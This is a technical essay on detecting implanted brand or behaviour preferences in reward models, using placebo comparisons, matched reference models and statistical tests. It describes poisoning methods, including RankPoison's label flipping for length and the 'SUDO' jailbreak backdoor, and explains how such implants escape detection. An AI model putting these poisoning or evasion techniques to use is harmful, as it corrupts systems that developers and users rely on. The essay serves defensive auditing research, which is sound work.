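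Reber and colleagues provide a way to measure a shift. Hahm and colleagues gave the same pairs to outside reward models. Baumgärtner and colleagues tested clean counterparts and substitute names, but didn't report how the clean models scored the substitutes, which a placebo test requires. Surveys such as the one by Bharadwaj and colleagues compare reward models with people, which can show that a preference is mistaken but not that it is unusual among reward models.

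### Calculating the excess shift

A placebo is a feature that should have the same side effects as the suspected one, but that the auditor has no reason to suspect. For the lemonade, it could be a rival brand in the same sentence. The calculation has five steps:

1. The auditor writes three versions of each answer, naming the lemonade, the rival or no brand.
2. The suspect model and all the reference models score every version.
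3. For each model, the auditor calculates the average shift from adding each name, and divides both shifts by that model's own spread of scores.
4. The auditor subtracts the rival's standardised shift from the lemonade's, which gives the model's net shift.
5. The auditor subtracts the references' average net shift from the suspect's. The result is the excess shift.

Here is an invented example with three references:

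| Model | Lemonade shift | Rival shift | Spread of scores | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | +0.90 | +0.30 | 1.5 | +0.40 |
| Reference A | +2.00 | +1.60 | 8.0 | +0.05 |
| Reference B | +0.02 | +0.03 | 0.1 | −0.10 |
| Reference C | +0.45 | +0.30 | 3.0 | +0.05 |

Reference A has the largest raw shift for the lemonade, but its scores are widely spread and its shift for the rival is almost as large. The references' net shifts average zero, so the suspect's excess shift is 0.40 standard deviations. An auditor can't judge whether that is large without knowing how much clean models vary, and three clean models are too few to estimate that.

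The auditor should measure the spread on ordinary answers that name no brand, using the same prompts for every model. If the auditor included the lemonade answers, a strong implant would widen the suspect model's spread and so shrink its standardised shift. The auditor should also calculate the spread from differences between answers to the same prompt, because the scores for each prompt have an arbitrary zero point.

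Subtracting the placebo simplifies the measurement, since the version without a brand cancels:

[R(lemonade) − R(no brand)] − [R(rival) − R(no brand)] = R(lemonade) − R(rival)

The auditor can therefore get the net shift by swapping one name for the other in a finished answer. Because no language model rewrites the answer, the comparison avoids the differences in polish or length that a rewrite could introduce. The same swap gives a win rate for the lemonade over the rival, which doesn't have to be divided by the spread of scores.

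### What a placebo can catch, and what it can hide

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which a control of this kind prevented a false conclusion. The researchers compared a clean question-answering model with one that misbehaved whenever it read the word "playfully". As a control, they also tested "talkative", a word about as common that triggered nothing. In several layers of the poisoned model, texts with and without "playfully" shared fewer internal features than in the clean model. The same drop appeared between harmless texts, so the researchers couldn't attribute it to the trigger.

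A rival brand may not be a neutral placebo. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 language models about 42 kinds of product. When asked to name a running shoe brand, the models mostly answered Nike. When asked to recommend one and then pick, they mostly chose Brooks. The most common answer changed for 26 of the 42 products, usually from a market leader to a smaller brand with a specialist following. If reward models have similar tastes, an auditor who tested Brooks with Nike as the placebo would find a preference for Brooks even in models where none had been implanted.

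A brand's nationality can matter too. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu et al., 2026) found that Gemini and GPT models markedly favoured American brands and other entities, while the Chinese model DeepSeek was more balanced. If the lemonade were American and the placebo French, the net shift would partly measure where each reward model's developers come from.

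A made-up name avoids these associations but creates a different mismatch. *Incumbent Advantage* notes that a language model's response to a brand reflects everything it has learned about that brand, including its products, endorsements and customers' opinions. The model has learned none of this about an invented lemonade. It is better to use several placebos, such as the market leader, a specialist brand from the same country and an invented name, and to check whether the lemonade's excess remains against each.

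Using a rival brand as a placebo can also remove part of the effect that the auditor is looking for. Baumgärtner and colleagues corrupted reward models to favour praise of Coca-Cola, and the models came to favour praise of Pepsi almost as much. The version without a brand is therefore still worth scoring. If the suspect model shows a stronger preference than the reference models for both the lemonade and its rival, an implant may have spread to similar names, or the model may favour answers with brand names in general.

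### Choosing the reference models

The reference models should be as similar to the suspect model as possible, apart from any tampering. Christian and colleagues showed that a reward model inherits some of its values from its base model, so the references should have the same base model as the suspect model.

Reference models should also have training data similar to the suspect model's, including a similar source of labels. Parikh followed three open language models through their training and found that the probability of choosing the recommended brand over the market leader rose by 11 to 24 percentage points when the models learned from preference pairs. For one of the three, Tulu 3, GPT-4o had rated the answers in the pairs. Training on those ratings moved Tulu's choices 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14. Parikh had to take those recommendations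 from a later release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers. A reference model whose labels came from a different judge might lack a brand preference that the suspect model acquired without anyone implanting it.

A model's preference for some brands depends on who developed it. When Parikh asked for a recommended AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other developers' models. An auditor who compared an Anthropic model only with other companies' models would see a large excess of Claude recommendations even if no attacker had implanted the preference.

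The date matters because training methods and brands change. Newer reward models penalise padding in school maths answers, which a 2023 model rewarded. A base model trained before the lemonade's launch can't have learned anything about it.

It is hard to find many public models that meet all these conditions, but relaxing them makes the comparison less reliable. References that differ from the suspect in many ways vary more, so a real implant is harder to distinguish from normal variation. Ten versions from one developer, on the other hand, may share so much that their results hardly vary, which makes any outside model look abnormal.

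An auditor with access to the training recipe can build reference models that are more similar to the audited reward model by retraining it on trusted data. One retrained model isn't enough, because training is partly random. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured biases in language models that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much larger with another, though averages over seeds were more stable.

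*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports on ten reward models that shared a base model and a dataset. Their scores for the same response had an average variance of more than 4, so a typical standard deviation was about 2 points. Some of this disagreement may come from the arbitrary constant in each model's scores for a prompt, so the variance doesn't show how much the models' preferences differed.

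Comparing a suspect model with a closely matched clean one can reveal tampering that a comparison with a general collection of clean models would miss. *When the World Lies* (2026) compared four poisoned and seven clean world models, which predict how an environment will change. On standard checks with clean data, three of the four poisoned models fell within the normal range of the clean ones. One poisoned model drifted slightly from its baseline, but the drift was too small to distinguish from the effect of a new random seed without a paired clean model. These checks measured general accuracy rather than the implanted behaviour, so a probe aimed at the right feature might have done better.

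Sometimes an auditor has no trustworthy reference. *ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of about 800 language models with implanted triggers, assumes that a defender can't count on having a clean one. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai build a substitute by training a public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its response to a rare trigger, so the two models diverge on prompts that contain the trigger. In eight models with implanted triggers, the average divergence on those prompts was 7 to 205 standard deviations above normal.

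The method was designed for language models. It would also work less well for a brand preference that appears on everyday questions, because the copy would learn the preference too.

### How unusual is a win rate of 77%?

In another invented audit, the suspect model scores the lemonade version above the rival version in 77% of 1,000 pairs. Ten clean reference models average 50% on the same pairs, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The auditor wants to know how often an eleventh clean model would score at least 27 points from that average.

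Dividing 27 by 8 gives 3.4 standard deviations. A normal distribution produces a value that extreme, in either direction, about 0.07% of the time. That figure is too small, because it treats the average and standard deviation of ten models as if they were exact. The usual correction is the test behind a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next observation:

t = (suspect − reference average) / (s × √(1 + 1/n))

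Here s is the standard deviation of the references and n is their number. The 1 under the square root accounts for the variation of a single new model, and the 1/n accounts for the error in the average. So t = 27 / (8 × √1.1) = 3.22. The auditor compares this with a t distribution with n − 1 = 9 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution because s is an estimate. This gives p = 0.01, about 14 times the first figure. The 95% prediction interval runs from 31% to 69%, so 77% is outside it.

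With fewer references, the interval can become too wide to be useful. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested sided with a user's wrong suggestion 44% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points. The upper end of the 95% prediction interval is about 96%, so a suspect model would have to endorse nearly every wrong suggestion to look abnormal compared with these five.

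The auditor is limited mainly by the number of reference models, and more pairs wouldn't help much. With 1,000 pairs, sampling error accounts for only about 4% of the variance among the references in the lemonade example, and the rest is real disagreement between models. The wording of the pairs may not add much variance either. For a test of bias in hiring decisions, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) generated its counterfactual variations three times from scratch, and the estimates had an average standard deviation of 0.64 percentage points.

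The t test also assumes that the win rates of clean models follow a normal distribution, which ten models are too few to confirm. If one clean model in fifty has an extreme preference for some brand, a sample of ten will probably not include such a model. Ranking avoids this assumption. If the suspect is clean and comparable to the references, each of the eleven models is equally likely to have the highest win rate, so the suspect comes top with probability 1/11, or 9%, whether its win rate is 77% or 99%. Getting this probability below 5% would take at least 20 references, and getting it to 1% would take 99.

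### Testing a hundred features

A p-value of 0.01 is fairly strong evidence if the auditor had a reason to test this lemonade, such as a tip from a former employee, but weak evidence if the lemonade was the most striking of 100 brands tested. A clean model should produce about one result this extreme in 100 probes, and if the probes are independent, it has a 63% chance of at least one.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% over 100 probes, the auditor needs a p-value below 0.0005. The lemonade probe's p-value of 0.01 is 20 times too large. With the same ten references, the suspect would need a win rate of about 94%. Even with unlimited references and the same average and spread, a win rate of 77% would narrowly fail, with a p-value of 0.0007. If the auditor only ranked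 the suspect against the references, they would need 1,999 references.

An auditor who retests the lemonade preference on fresh pairs still needs a correction. New pairs can show that the preference is real, but every clean model has some real preferences that are unusual, and an auditor who searches widely enough will find one. For example, Wang and colleagues found a preference for triple spaces in a leading reward model.

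Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the probes overlap, as probes for ten brands of soft drink might. An auditor can instead treat each of the eleven models in turn as the suspect, compare it with the other ten on all 100 probes, and record its most extreme result. The real suspect is unusual if its most extreme result is larger than any other model's. This method accounts for the overlap and shows how extreme a clean model's most extreme preference usually is. But it still ranks only eleven models, so the p-value can't go below 1/11.

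An auditor can also compare the number of unusual results with the number expected by chance. Hahm and colleagues tested whether their corrupted language model's answers to a prompt fell into two groups, which would suggest that the model was pairing good answers with the keyword. They ran the test on 200 prompts at a threshold of p = 0.01, so chance alone should flag about two. The test flagged two prompts for an ordinary model and 50 for the corrupted one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", the actual trigger. As a practical detector, though, the method had a false positive rate of 56%.

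### Why most alarms may be false

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the model is clean. It isn't the probability that the model is clean, which also depends on how common corrupted models are.

Suppose 1% of reward models are corrupted, and an audit flags 90% of those but also 5% of clean models. Among 10,000 models, the audit flags 90 of the 100 corrupted ones and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only 15% of the 585 flagged models are corrupted. The audit is more useful for reassurance, since only about one in a thousand of the models that pass is corrupted.

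The 5% has to be the false alarm rate for all 100 probes together. An auditor who applied a 5% threshold to each of 100 independent probes would flag nearly every clean model.

Nobody knows the true share of corrupted reward models, but an auditor can use odds to see how much it matters. An alarm multiplies the odds of corruption by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, which here is 0.90/0.05 = 18. Prior odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, or a 15% chance of corruption. If 10% of models were corrupted, the same alarm would imply a 67% chance. A second piece of evidence would raise the 15% to 77% if it were also 18 times as likely for a corrupted model as for a clean one, and if it were independent of the first, which a rerun of the same probe is not.

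### What image classifiers taught

Researchers who looked for implants in image classifiers faced the same problem on a larger scale. In 2020, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a programme called TrojAI. In each round of its competition, research teams received many trained models and had to work out which contained a trojan, an implanted behaviour that a trigger activates. In the second round, the models classified synthetic traffic signs. A small coloured polygon or a photo filter could make a trojaned model mistake one sign for another.

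Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) report in *EX-RAY* that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in that round's training set had natural triggers that were hard to tell from implanted ones. In one clean model, two of the signs were blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre, so the model was right to pay attention to the symbol. But a patch resembling one of the symbols was enough to make it mistake one sign for the other.

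The number of natural triggers found depended on how large a patch the scanner allowed. Liu and colleagues used a scanner called ABS, which looks for the smallest patch that reliably changes a model's answer. It raised false alarms for 218 of the 552 clean models when patches were limited to 900 pixels, and for more than 400 when the limit was 3,200 pixels. A large enough patch can cover the original sign with another one.

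EX-RAY checks whether a trigger is made of the features that distinguish the two classes anyway. For a trigger that turns sign A into sign B, it works as follows:

1. It finds the smallest set of internal features that, when exchanged between images of A and images of B, makes the model classify each as the other.
2. It finds the corresponding set for images of A with and without the trigger.
3. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger only adds what makes a B look like a B, so EX-RAY treats it as natural. If they differ, it treats the trigger as implanted.

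The exchange has to work in both directions because a patch can also change the answer by hiding the features that identify an A. A search that only copied features from B to A would miss such patches.

On the second round's polygon triggers, EX-RAY cut the scanner's false alarms from 218 to 19, but it also cut correct detections from 254 to 198 of the 276 trojaned models. Across all the datasets tested, it removed 78–100% of the false alarms and lost up to 30% of the correct detections.

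That is a good tradeoff in a competition where half of the models are trojaned, but alarms would still be unreliable where trojans are rare. If 1% of models had a trojan, the scanner's polygon alarms would be right about 2% of the time without EX-RAY and about 17% with it.

### How common and how strong were natural trojans?

In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues studied false alarms by looking for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. These made up 4–14% of the clean models in most of the first twelve rounds, and 7% (126 of 1,730) across all twelve.

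In the second round there were only 2 out of 72, far below the 40% in *EX-RAY*, but the two figures measure different things. The 40% describes the training models and roughly matches the false-alarm rate of a single scanner, while the final report's count covers errors that several teams shared on a separate test set. By then, the best detectors may also have included filters such as EX-RAY.

The misjudged models had often gone through more adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately misleading inputs. In the fifth round, half of them had been trained on one of the eleven datasets, a collection of grocery reviews. These patterns didn't hold in every round, and the researchers didn't establish their cause. Still, the patterns suggest that a clean model with an unusual training history is more likely to look corrupted.

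The natural triggers were also weaker. In the eleventh round, the researchers searched clean and trojaned classifiers for small patches that would change the model's answer. Some of the patches they found reproduced an implanted trigger. Of the rest, none that resembled an implanted trigger in size and position worked more than 80% of the time, while the implanted triggers almost always worked. The researchers concluded that natural triggers had probably not distorted the competition's results.

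However, that round had only one widely misjudged clean model out of 108, so it was a poor place to look for natural triggers that fool detectors. According to the lessons listed in the report, natural vulnerabilities often led to false alarms, and false alarms remained a problem throughout the programme.

### What carries over to reward models

An auditor can't use a preference's strength to decide whether it was implanted. Implants were stronger than natural triggers in TrojAI, but its organisers designed them to work nearly every time. In reward models, implanted preferences for bold text and lists have been no stronger than natural ones.

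Adding probes gives an auditor more ways to find something suspicious in a clean reward model, just as raising the limit on patch size did for the scanner with clean classifiers. False alarms were concentrated in certain datasets and training methods, which is another reason to choose reference models that closely match the one being audited. TrojAI's detectors were also very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, so a threshold that works for one family of reward models may fail for another.

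EX-RAY's central idea could be adapted to reward models, although nobody seems to have tried it. A classifier has two classes to compare, but a reward model has only scores. The nearest equivalent would be to compare good and poor answers to the same prompts and find the internal features that account for the difference in score. The auditor would then check whether naming the lemonade raises the score through the same features. If it does, the reward model may be treating the name as a sign of a specific, well-informed answer. If the name raises the score through features that don't affect ordinary judgements of quality, an implant becomes more plausible.

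The test could wrongly flag a natural preference, because a preference for an odd word such as "goblin" might have its own separate features. It could also miss an implanted preference, because an attacker who always put the lemonade in good answers might teach the reward model to connect the lemonade's name with quality.

### From an anomaly to an explanation

An excess shift that remains after all these checks shows that the suspect model differs from the references, but not why. In Parikh's study, the preference data that changed the models' brand choices contained almost no brands. A search of one model's 260,000 preference pairs for requests for advice about the products in question found only three preferred answers and one rejected answer that named the recommended brand. Parikh suspects that the models picked up a general taste from the judges that labelled the data. A reward model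 could acquire an unusual preference for a lemonade in the same indirect way.

Next, the auditor traces where the preference pairs came from, checking who labelled each batch and whether the files still match the versions the supplier delivered. If most of the pairs that name the lemonade came from one contributor, and the lemonade answer nearly always won, the auditor has reason to suspect that contributor's pairs.

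Automatic screening of the data is less likely to show whether a preference was implanted. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested screens that look for preference pairs with unusual reward scores in data for image generators. When set to flag 5% of clean pairs, they caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned ones, which is little better than flagging pairs at random. A batch that passes such a screen may still be the source of the preference.

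Retraining gives more direct evidence. The auditor retrains the reward model without the suspect batch, then separately without a random batch of the same size, using several random seeds for each. If the lemonade's win rate falls from 77% to 52% without the suspect batch but stays near 77% without the random one, the suspect batch caused the preference. Adding the suspect batch to a trusted dataset should then produce the preference in a new model. If removing the suspect batch changes nothing, the cause may lie in other data, in the base model or in a direct alteration of the finished reward model. Retraining from a trusted copy of the base model would help to tell these causes apart.

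Even if a batch clearly caused the preference, its contributors may not have meant to implant one. A recipe site owned by the lemonade's maker could have contributed thousands of excellent answers that happen to name its own product. To establish intent, the auditor needs evidence about people, such as access logs, payments, messages or a contributor who used several false identities. The pairs may also help if they are hard to explain without intent, for example if hundreds of them contain two answers that differ only in the brand, and the lemonade wins every time.

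## When does the comparison miss an implant or accuse a clean model?

A comparison with reference models can miss an implant that only enlarges an ordinary bias, one that needs a trigger the probe lacks, or one that the references share. It can also flag a clean model that is unusual because its developers corrected a bias. All four problems have partial remedies, but the best ones require access to the training data or recipe.

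### An implant that looks like an ordinary bias

Many companies charge for chatbot answers by the token, so an attacker could profit from making answers longer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, implanted a preference for length by flipping 5% of the labels in a public dataset of 330,000 preference pairs about harmlessness. Their method, RankPoison, chooses the labels in three steps:

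1. It finds the pairs in which the preferred response is the shorter one.
2. It keeps those whose two responses get similar scores from a clean reward model, so that flipping the label does little damage to the model's judgement of harm.
3. It flips the pairs with the largest difference in length.

The researchers trained reward models and policies from LLaMA-7B, a small language model of the time. For comparison, they flipped 5% of labels at random among the pairs from step 1.

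| Training data | Longer response scores higher | Safer response scores higher | Average answer from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.5% | 69.9% | 63 tokens |
| Random flips | 46.1% | 69.9% | 74 tokens |
| RankPoison | 50.2% | 69.0% | 86 tokens |

The corrupted reward model looks neutral on length. An auditor who assumed that 50% was normal would suspect the clean model instead. (These are ordinary test pairs, so the clean model's 41.5% may only mean that the harmful responses in this dataset tend to be longer.)

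The excess over the clean counterpart is 8.7 percentage points. With ten reference models, the 95% prediction interval extends about 2.4 standard deviations either side of their average, so this excess would fall outside it only if the standard deviation were below 3.7 points. Clean models probably vary more than that on length. In the maths test by Fein and colleagues, padding a correct solution raised one clean model's accuracy by 34 points and lowered another's by 25. Accuracy is a different measure, but this variation suggests that a comparison with ordinary reference models would miss the implant.

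The effect on the policy was much easier to see. Its answers were 36% longer than the clean policy's on average, and longer on 73% of prompts. When the researchers left out step 2, the reward model's win rate for longer responses rose only from 50.2% to 51.7%, but the policy's average answer grew from 86 to 116 tokens. The win rate is a poor measure of the damage here, so an auditor should also train or select a policy with the suspect reward model and measure the result.

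A clean counterpart trained on trusted data would help most. With 1,000 test pairs per model, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 points, so an auditor who averages over several random seeds could detect an excess of 8.7 points.

Another option is to look for the flipped labels directly. Wang and colleagues deleted the 5% of training pairs with the highest penalty, on the theory that false labels are hard to fit. The policy's average answer shrank only to 77 tokens, and the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. Step 2 probably explains the weak result, because RankPoison flips pairs that a clean model scores almost equally, and the penalty on such pairs is unremarkable whether or not the label is flipped.

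Influence functions, a more targeted tool, estimate without retraining how a reward model's error on a chosen validation set would change if one training pair had less weight. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) flipped labels to simulate annotators who favour length or sycophancy, and found the flipped pairs more reliably with influence functions than with any other method it tested. But the auditor first has to suspect a particular bias and choose validation pairs that would expose it.

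Such labels don't prove intent. Shapira and colleagues point out that a systematic tilt in a learned reward reflects statistical patterns in the feedback. Annotators who sincerely find longer answers more helpful could produce the same tilt.

### Preferences that need a trigger

An attacker can also make a preference depend on the prompt. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) added the word "SUDO" to the end of some prompts in a harmlessness dataset and swapped the labels on those pairs, so that the more harmful response counted as better. They then trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B on this data and measured how often the models scored the safer response higher.

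| Share of pairs corrupted | Safer response wins, no trigger | Safer response wins, with "SUDO" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212 pairs) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |

Without the trigger, the corrupted models are as accurate as the clean one, so adding more probes or reference models wouldn't help detect them. 212 corrupted pairs are enough to make the reward model favour the harmful response in most cases when the trigger is present. Six other triggers worked about as well, including a single dollar sign.

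To test a suspected trigger, an auditor can score the same two responses, A and B, with and without it in the prompt:

trigger effect = [R(prompt + trigger, A) − R(prompt + trigger, B)] − [R(prompt, A) − R(prompt, B)]

Guessing the trigger is the hard part. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so trying each one on 100 pairs of responses would take 6.4 million scores, which is feasible. But there are about a billion two-token combinations, too many to test this way.

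The trigger can also be an ordinary word. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues flipped labels only for prompts containing "How". The share of pairs in which the longer response scored higher rose from 32.9% to 64.8% on those prompts, but only from 43.6% to 44.3% on all others. Judging from the paper's averages, a little under a fifth of the test pairs had the trigger, so an auditor who pooled all the prompts would find an excess of about 7 points instead of 32. Breaking the results down by question type would reveal the larger effect.

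The policy in that experiment was less selective than the reward model. Its answers to prompts without "How" averaged 71 tokens, compared with 62 for the clean policy, so testing the policy might reveal a conditional implant even if the auditor never guesses the condition.

Some triggers have no fixed wording. *GREAT* (2025) uses emotional prompts, such as angry ones, as the trigger. A search for suspicious words wouldn't find this trigger, but an auditor who varied the tone of the prompts might.

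A preference can also be narrow because it applies to only one subject. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained, for auditing research, on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. According to these documents, reward models favor chocolate in recipes, a country's population in brackets after its name, and needless decimal places. These fictional biases show how specific a probe might have to be. Suppose 10 of an auditor's 1,000 prompts ask for recipes, and the version with chocolate wins all 10 and half of the rest. The overall win rate would be 50.5%, which looks like no preference.

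Access to the training data makes a fixed trigger much easier to find. For each word in the prompts, the auditor can check how often a clean reward model agrees with the labels on pairs whose prompts contain it. The clean model in the "SUDO" experiment agreed with about 73% of honest labels, so it should agree with only about 27% of swapped ones. On 212 swapped pairs, the auditor would find roughly 57 agreements instead of the expected 155, a gap far too large to be chance. The method would work less well against RankPoison, which swaps the labels on pairs that a clean model scores almost equally.

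A trigger implanted in the reward model may not carry over to the policy. Rando and Tramèr had to corrupt about 5% of the data before reinforcement learning produced a policy that responded to the trigger, or 3% if they trained for longer or targeted a single topic. But if a developer used the reward model for best-of-N selection on live prompts, a user could type the trigger and influence the scores directly, so corrupting less of the data might be enough.

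### What a trigger changes inside the model

A reward model's internal activity may show signs of a trigger even when probes can't find it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examined one of the corrupted models that Rando and Tramèr released, along with three models not known to be corrupted. It used sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once.

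The study collected pairs that a reward model ranked correctly until the trigger reversed the ranking, then trained classifiers to tell the reversed pairs from the originals. On the harmlessness data, a classifier using the model's raw activity was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, while one using the sparse features was right 93% of the time. Suppressing the features that the trigger had activated most restored the correct ranking in about 95% of the reversed pairs and preserved it in about 96% of the ordinary ones. The trigger therefore seems to act through a small set of features.

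This is of limited use for detection because the classifier learned from examples that contained the trigger, and an auditor who had such examples would already know about the implant. The study also reversed the other three models' rankings by repeatedly rewording the responses without changing their meaning, and its classifiers detected those reversals about as well. An unusual internal pattern can therefore indicate either an ordinary weakness or an implant.

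The result for the language model trained on fictional biases is slightly more encouraging. Sheshadri and colleagues looked for the most active features across its training prompts, and found one that fired when the model added a country's population, a film recommendation or a needless decimal. They used a sparse autoencoder made for the original model, so the method didn't require knowing the biases in advance. However, they knew the biases when they interpreted the feature, and they didn't test whether an auditor who didn't know them would have recognised it.

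### References that share the fault

The excess shift is the difference between the suspect's shift and the references', so any shift they all share cancels out. If the suspect and all the references were trained on a corrupted dataset that raises the lemonade's win rate by 27 points in each of them, the excess is zero.

Even a few contaminated references can hide an implant. In the earlier invented audit, the suspect's win rate was 77%, and ten clean references averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 8 points. Now suppose that some of the ten have the same implant, and so average 77% themselves:

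| Contaminated references | Excess | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 27 points | 3.2 | 0.01 |
| 1 of 10 | 24 points | 2.0 | 0.08 |
| 2 of 10 | 22 points | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| 5 of 10 | 14 points | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| 10 of 10 | 0 points | 0 | 1 |

One contaminated reference is enough to push the p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05, mainly because it widens the spread of the reference results, though it also raises their average slightly. An auditor should therefore look at the individual results as well as the average, since one reference at 77% would stand out among nine near 50%.

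The same contamination can make a clean model look as if it has an implant. If all ten references have the implant and the suspect doesn't, the suspect's 50% is 27 points below normal, with the same p-value of 0.01, so the suspect would appear to have been trained to dislike the lemonade.

Open reward models share a lot of training data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a series of reward models, built on Qwen and Llama base models, that were all trained on one collection, SynPref-40M. Three of the five models that Fein and colleagues tested belong to this series. Ghazaryan and Dönmez note that two of their five reward models also have related training data. One was trained on version 0.2 of Skywork's earlier collection of 80,000 pairs, and the other on the same pairs with added GPT-4o ratings of how much better the preferred response was. Four of their five models were built on Llama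 or Mistral base models.

An accidental fault has already spread through shared data of this kind. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that the first version of the 80,000-pair collection contained prompts that overlapped with RewardBench. Retraining on about 77,000 cleaned pairs did not lower the models' overall performance. The paper warns that the problem isn't unique to its dataset, and that developers have used similar data to train many open reward models, including some of the highest-ranked. The contamination involved benchmark prompts rather than a brand preference, but an implant in a popular dataset could spread the same way.

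Shared data also makes the references look more consistent than they are. Suppose ten references have a correlation of 0.5 with one another because they share data, and the suspect comes from a different developer. The references' average is then less certain than the t formula assumes, and the true standard error is about 1.7 times the calculated one. A t of 3.2 should therefore be about 1.9, which is no longer significant.

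Reference models that share the suspect model's data and base model are the best guide to what is normal for it, but they may share its faults. The best solution is to use two groups of references, one closely related to the suspect model and one unrelated. If the lemonade wins 77% of the time in the suspect model and the related models but 50% in the unrelated ones, the cause is probably something the related models have in common, and the auditor should examine the shared data and base model.

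### Clean models whose developers corrected a bias

Developers who try to remove a bias, as some do openly, can make a clean reward model unusual. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds a reward model from a rubric, with a coefficient for each kind of behaviour. The model learned a positive coefficient for sycophancy, although the written principles behind its training labels discourage sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a second version in which undesirable behaviours could not have positive coefficients. Compared with ordinary reward models, this version could look as if someone had implanted an aversion to agreeing with the user.

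A correction can also be as large as an implant. BIASREDUCER, a method by Liu and colleagues, changes only the last layer of a reward model. They tested it on pairs from Chatbot Arena in which style conflicts with the human preference. The reward model built on Mistral-7B agreed with people on 20% of these pairs before the edit and 56% after. This 36-point change is within the range of the excesses for the implants in the earlier experiments, which were 25 to 66 points.

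An auditor who can obtain the original model can easily identify such an edit, because only the last layer differs. Retraining on new data leaves no such clear trace, and neither does the data curation that probably made newer reward models penalise long maths solutions.

Corrections for known biases don't always work as intended, which makes corrected models harder to interpret. Lamparth and colleagues took the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had studied and applied the correction by Huang and colleagues, which subtracts the trend between length and score across a whole dataset. On general instructions, with all responses pooled, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so the correction appeared to work by this measure.

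Best-of-N selection compares only responses to the same prompt, however. Within prompts, the correlations changed as follows:

| Reward model | General instructions, before | After | School maths, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.297 | +0.015 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | +0.030 | +0.146 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.022 | +0.112 |
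| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | +0.134 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | +0.074 |

On general instructions, three of the four newer models ended with a stronger link between length and score than before, and the link now favoured shorter responses. On school maths, all four ended with a stronger link that favoured longer responses.

This is probably because the trend in score with length differs between the whole dataset and responses to the same prompt. Suppose scores rise by 0.3 points per hundred words across the dataset, but by only 0.1 among responses to the same prompt. Subtracting 0.3 leaves a trend of −0.2 within each prompt, so the correction overshoots. On maths, the trend across the dataset may be negative, because harder problems need longer solutions and the small model that wrote the solutions gets harder problems wrong more often. Subtracting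 a negative trend would then add a preference for length.

The practical effects were mostly small. The largest was a drop in AllenAI-Llama-8B's best-of-64 accuracy on school maths, from 71.5% to 67.9%. But an auditor who compared one of these corrected models with uncorrected references could find an odd length preference, whose direction depended on the prompts, even though nobody had tampered with the model.

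A correction can also strengthen a different bias, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. In a separate experiment, already mentioned for its effect on confidence, they trained a small Llama policy on Skywork-Llama-8B's scores minus a penalty for length:

reward = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They tried three values of λ, with four training runs for each:

| λ | Average length | Stated confidence | Correct answers to trivia questions |
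|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 tokens | 80% | 56% |
| 4 | 188 tokens | 82% | 52% |
| 8 | 170 tokens | 84% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also became more confident and less accurate on the trivia questions, where the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed at about 61%, so it hadn't become worse at everything. The researchers suspect that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words and which the reward model already scored low, but they didn't test this directly.

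An auditor who saw only the policy might suspect an implanted preference for confidence. Testing the reward model alone wouldn't explain the policy's confidence, because the penalty used in training isn't part of that model. The auditor needs the complete training reward, including any penalties.

Length may also be linked to agreement. In 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, Lamparth and colleagues found that responses siding with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty could therefore favour agreement by accident, although their trained policies showed no significant change in sycophancy.

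They also prove that no measurement on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every response is known. Suppose length and quality are unrelated in the test set. Removing a reward for length improves a policy whose longer responses tend to be worse but harms one whose longer responses tend to be better, and the test results are identical in both cases. None of the 30 published studies they surveyed reported enough evidence to show that a correction had removed a bias without strengthening another.

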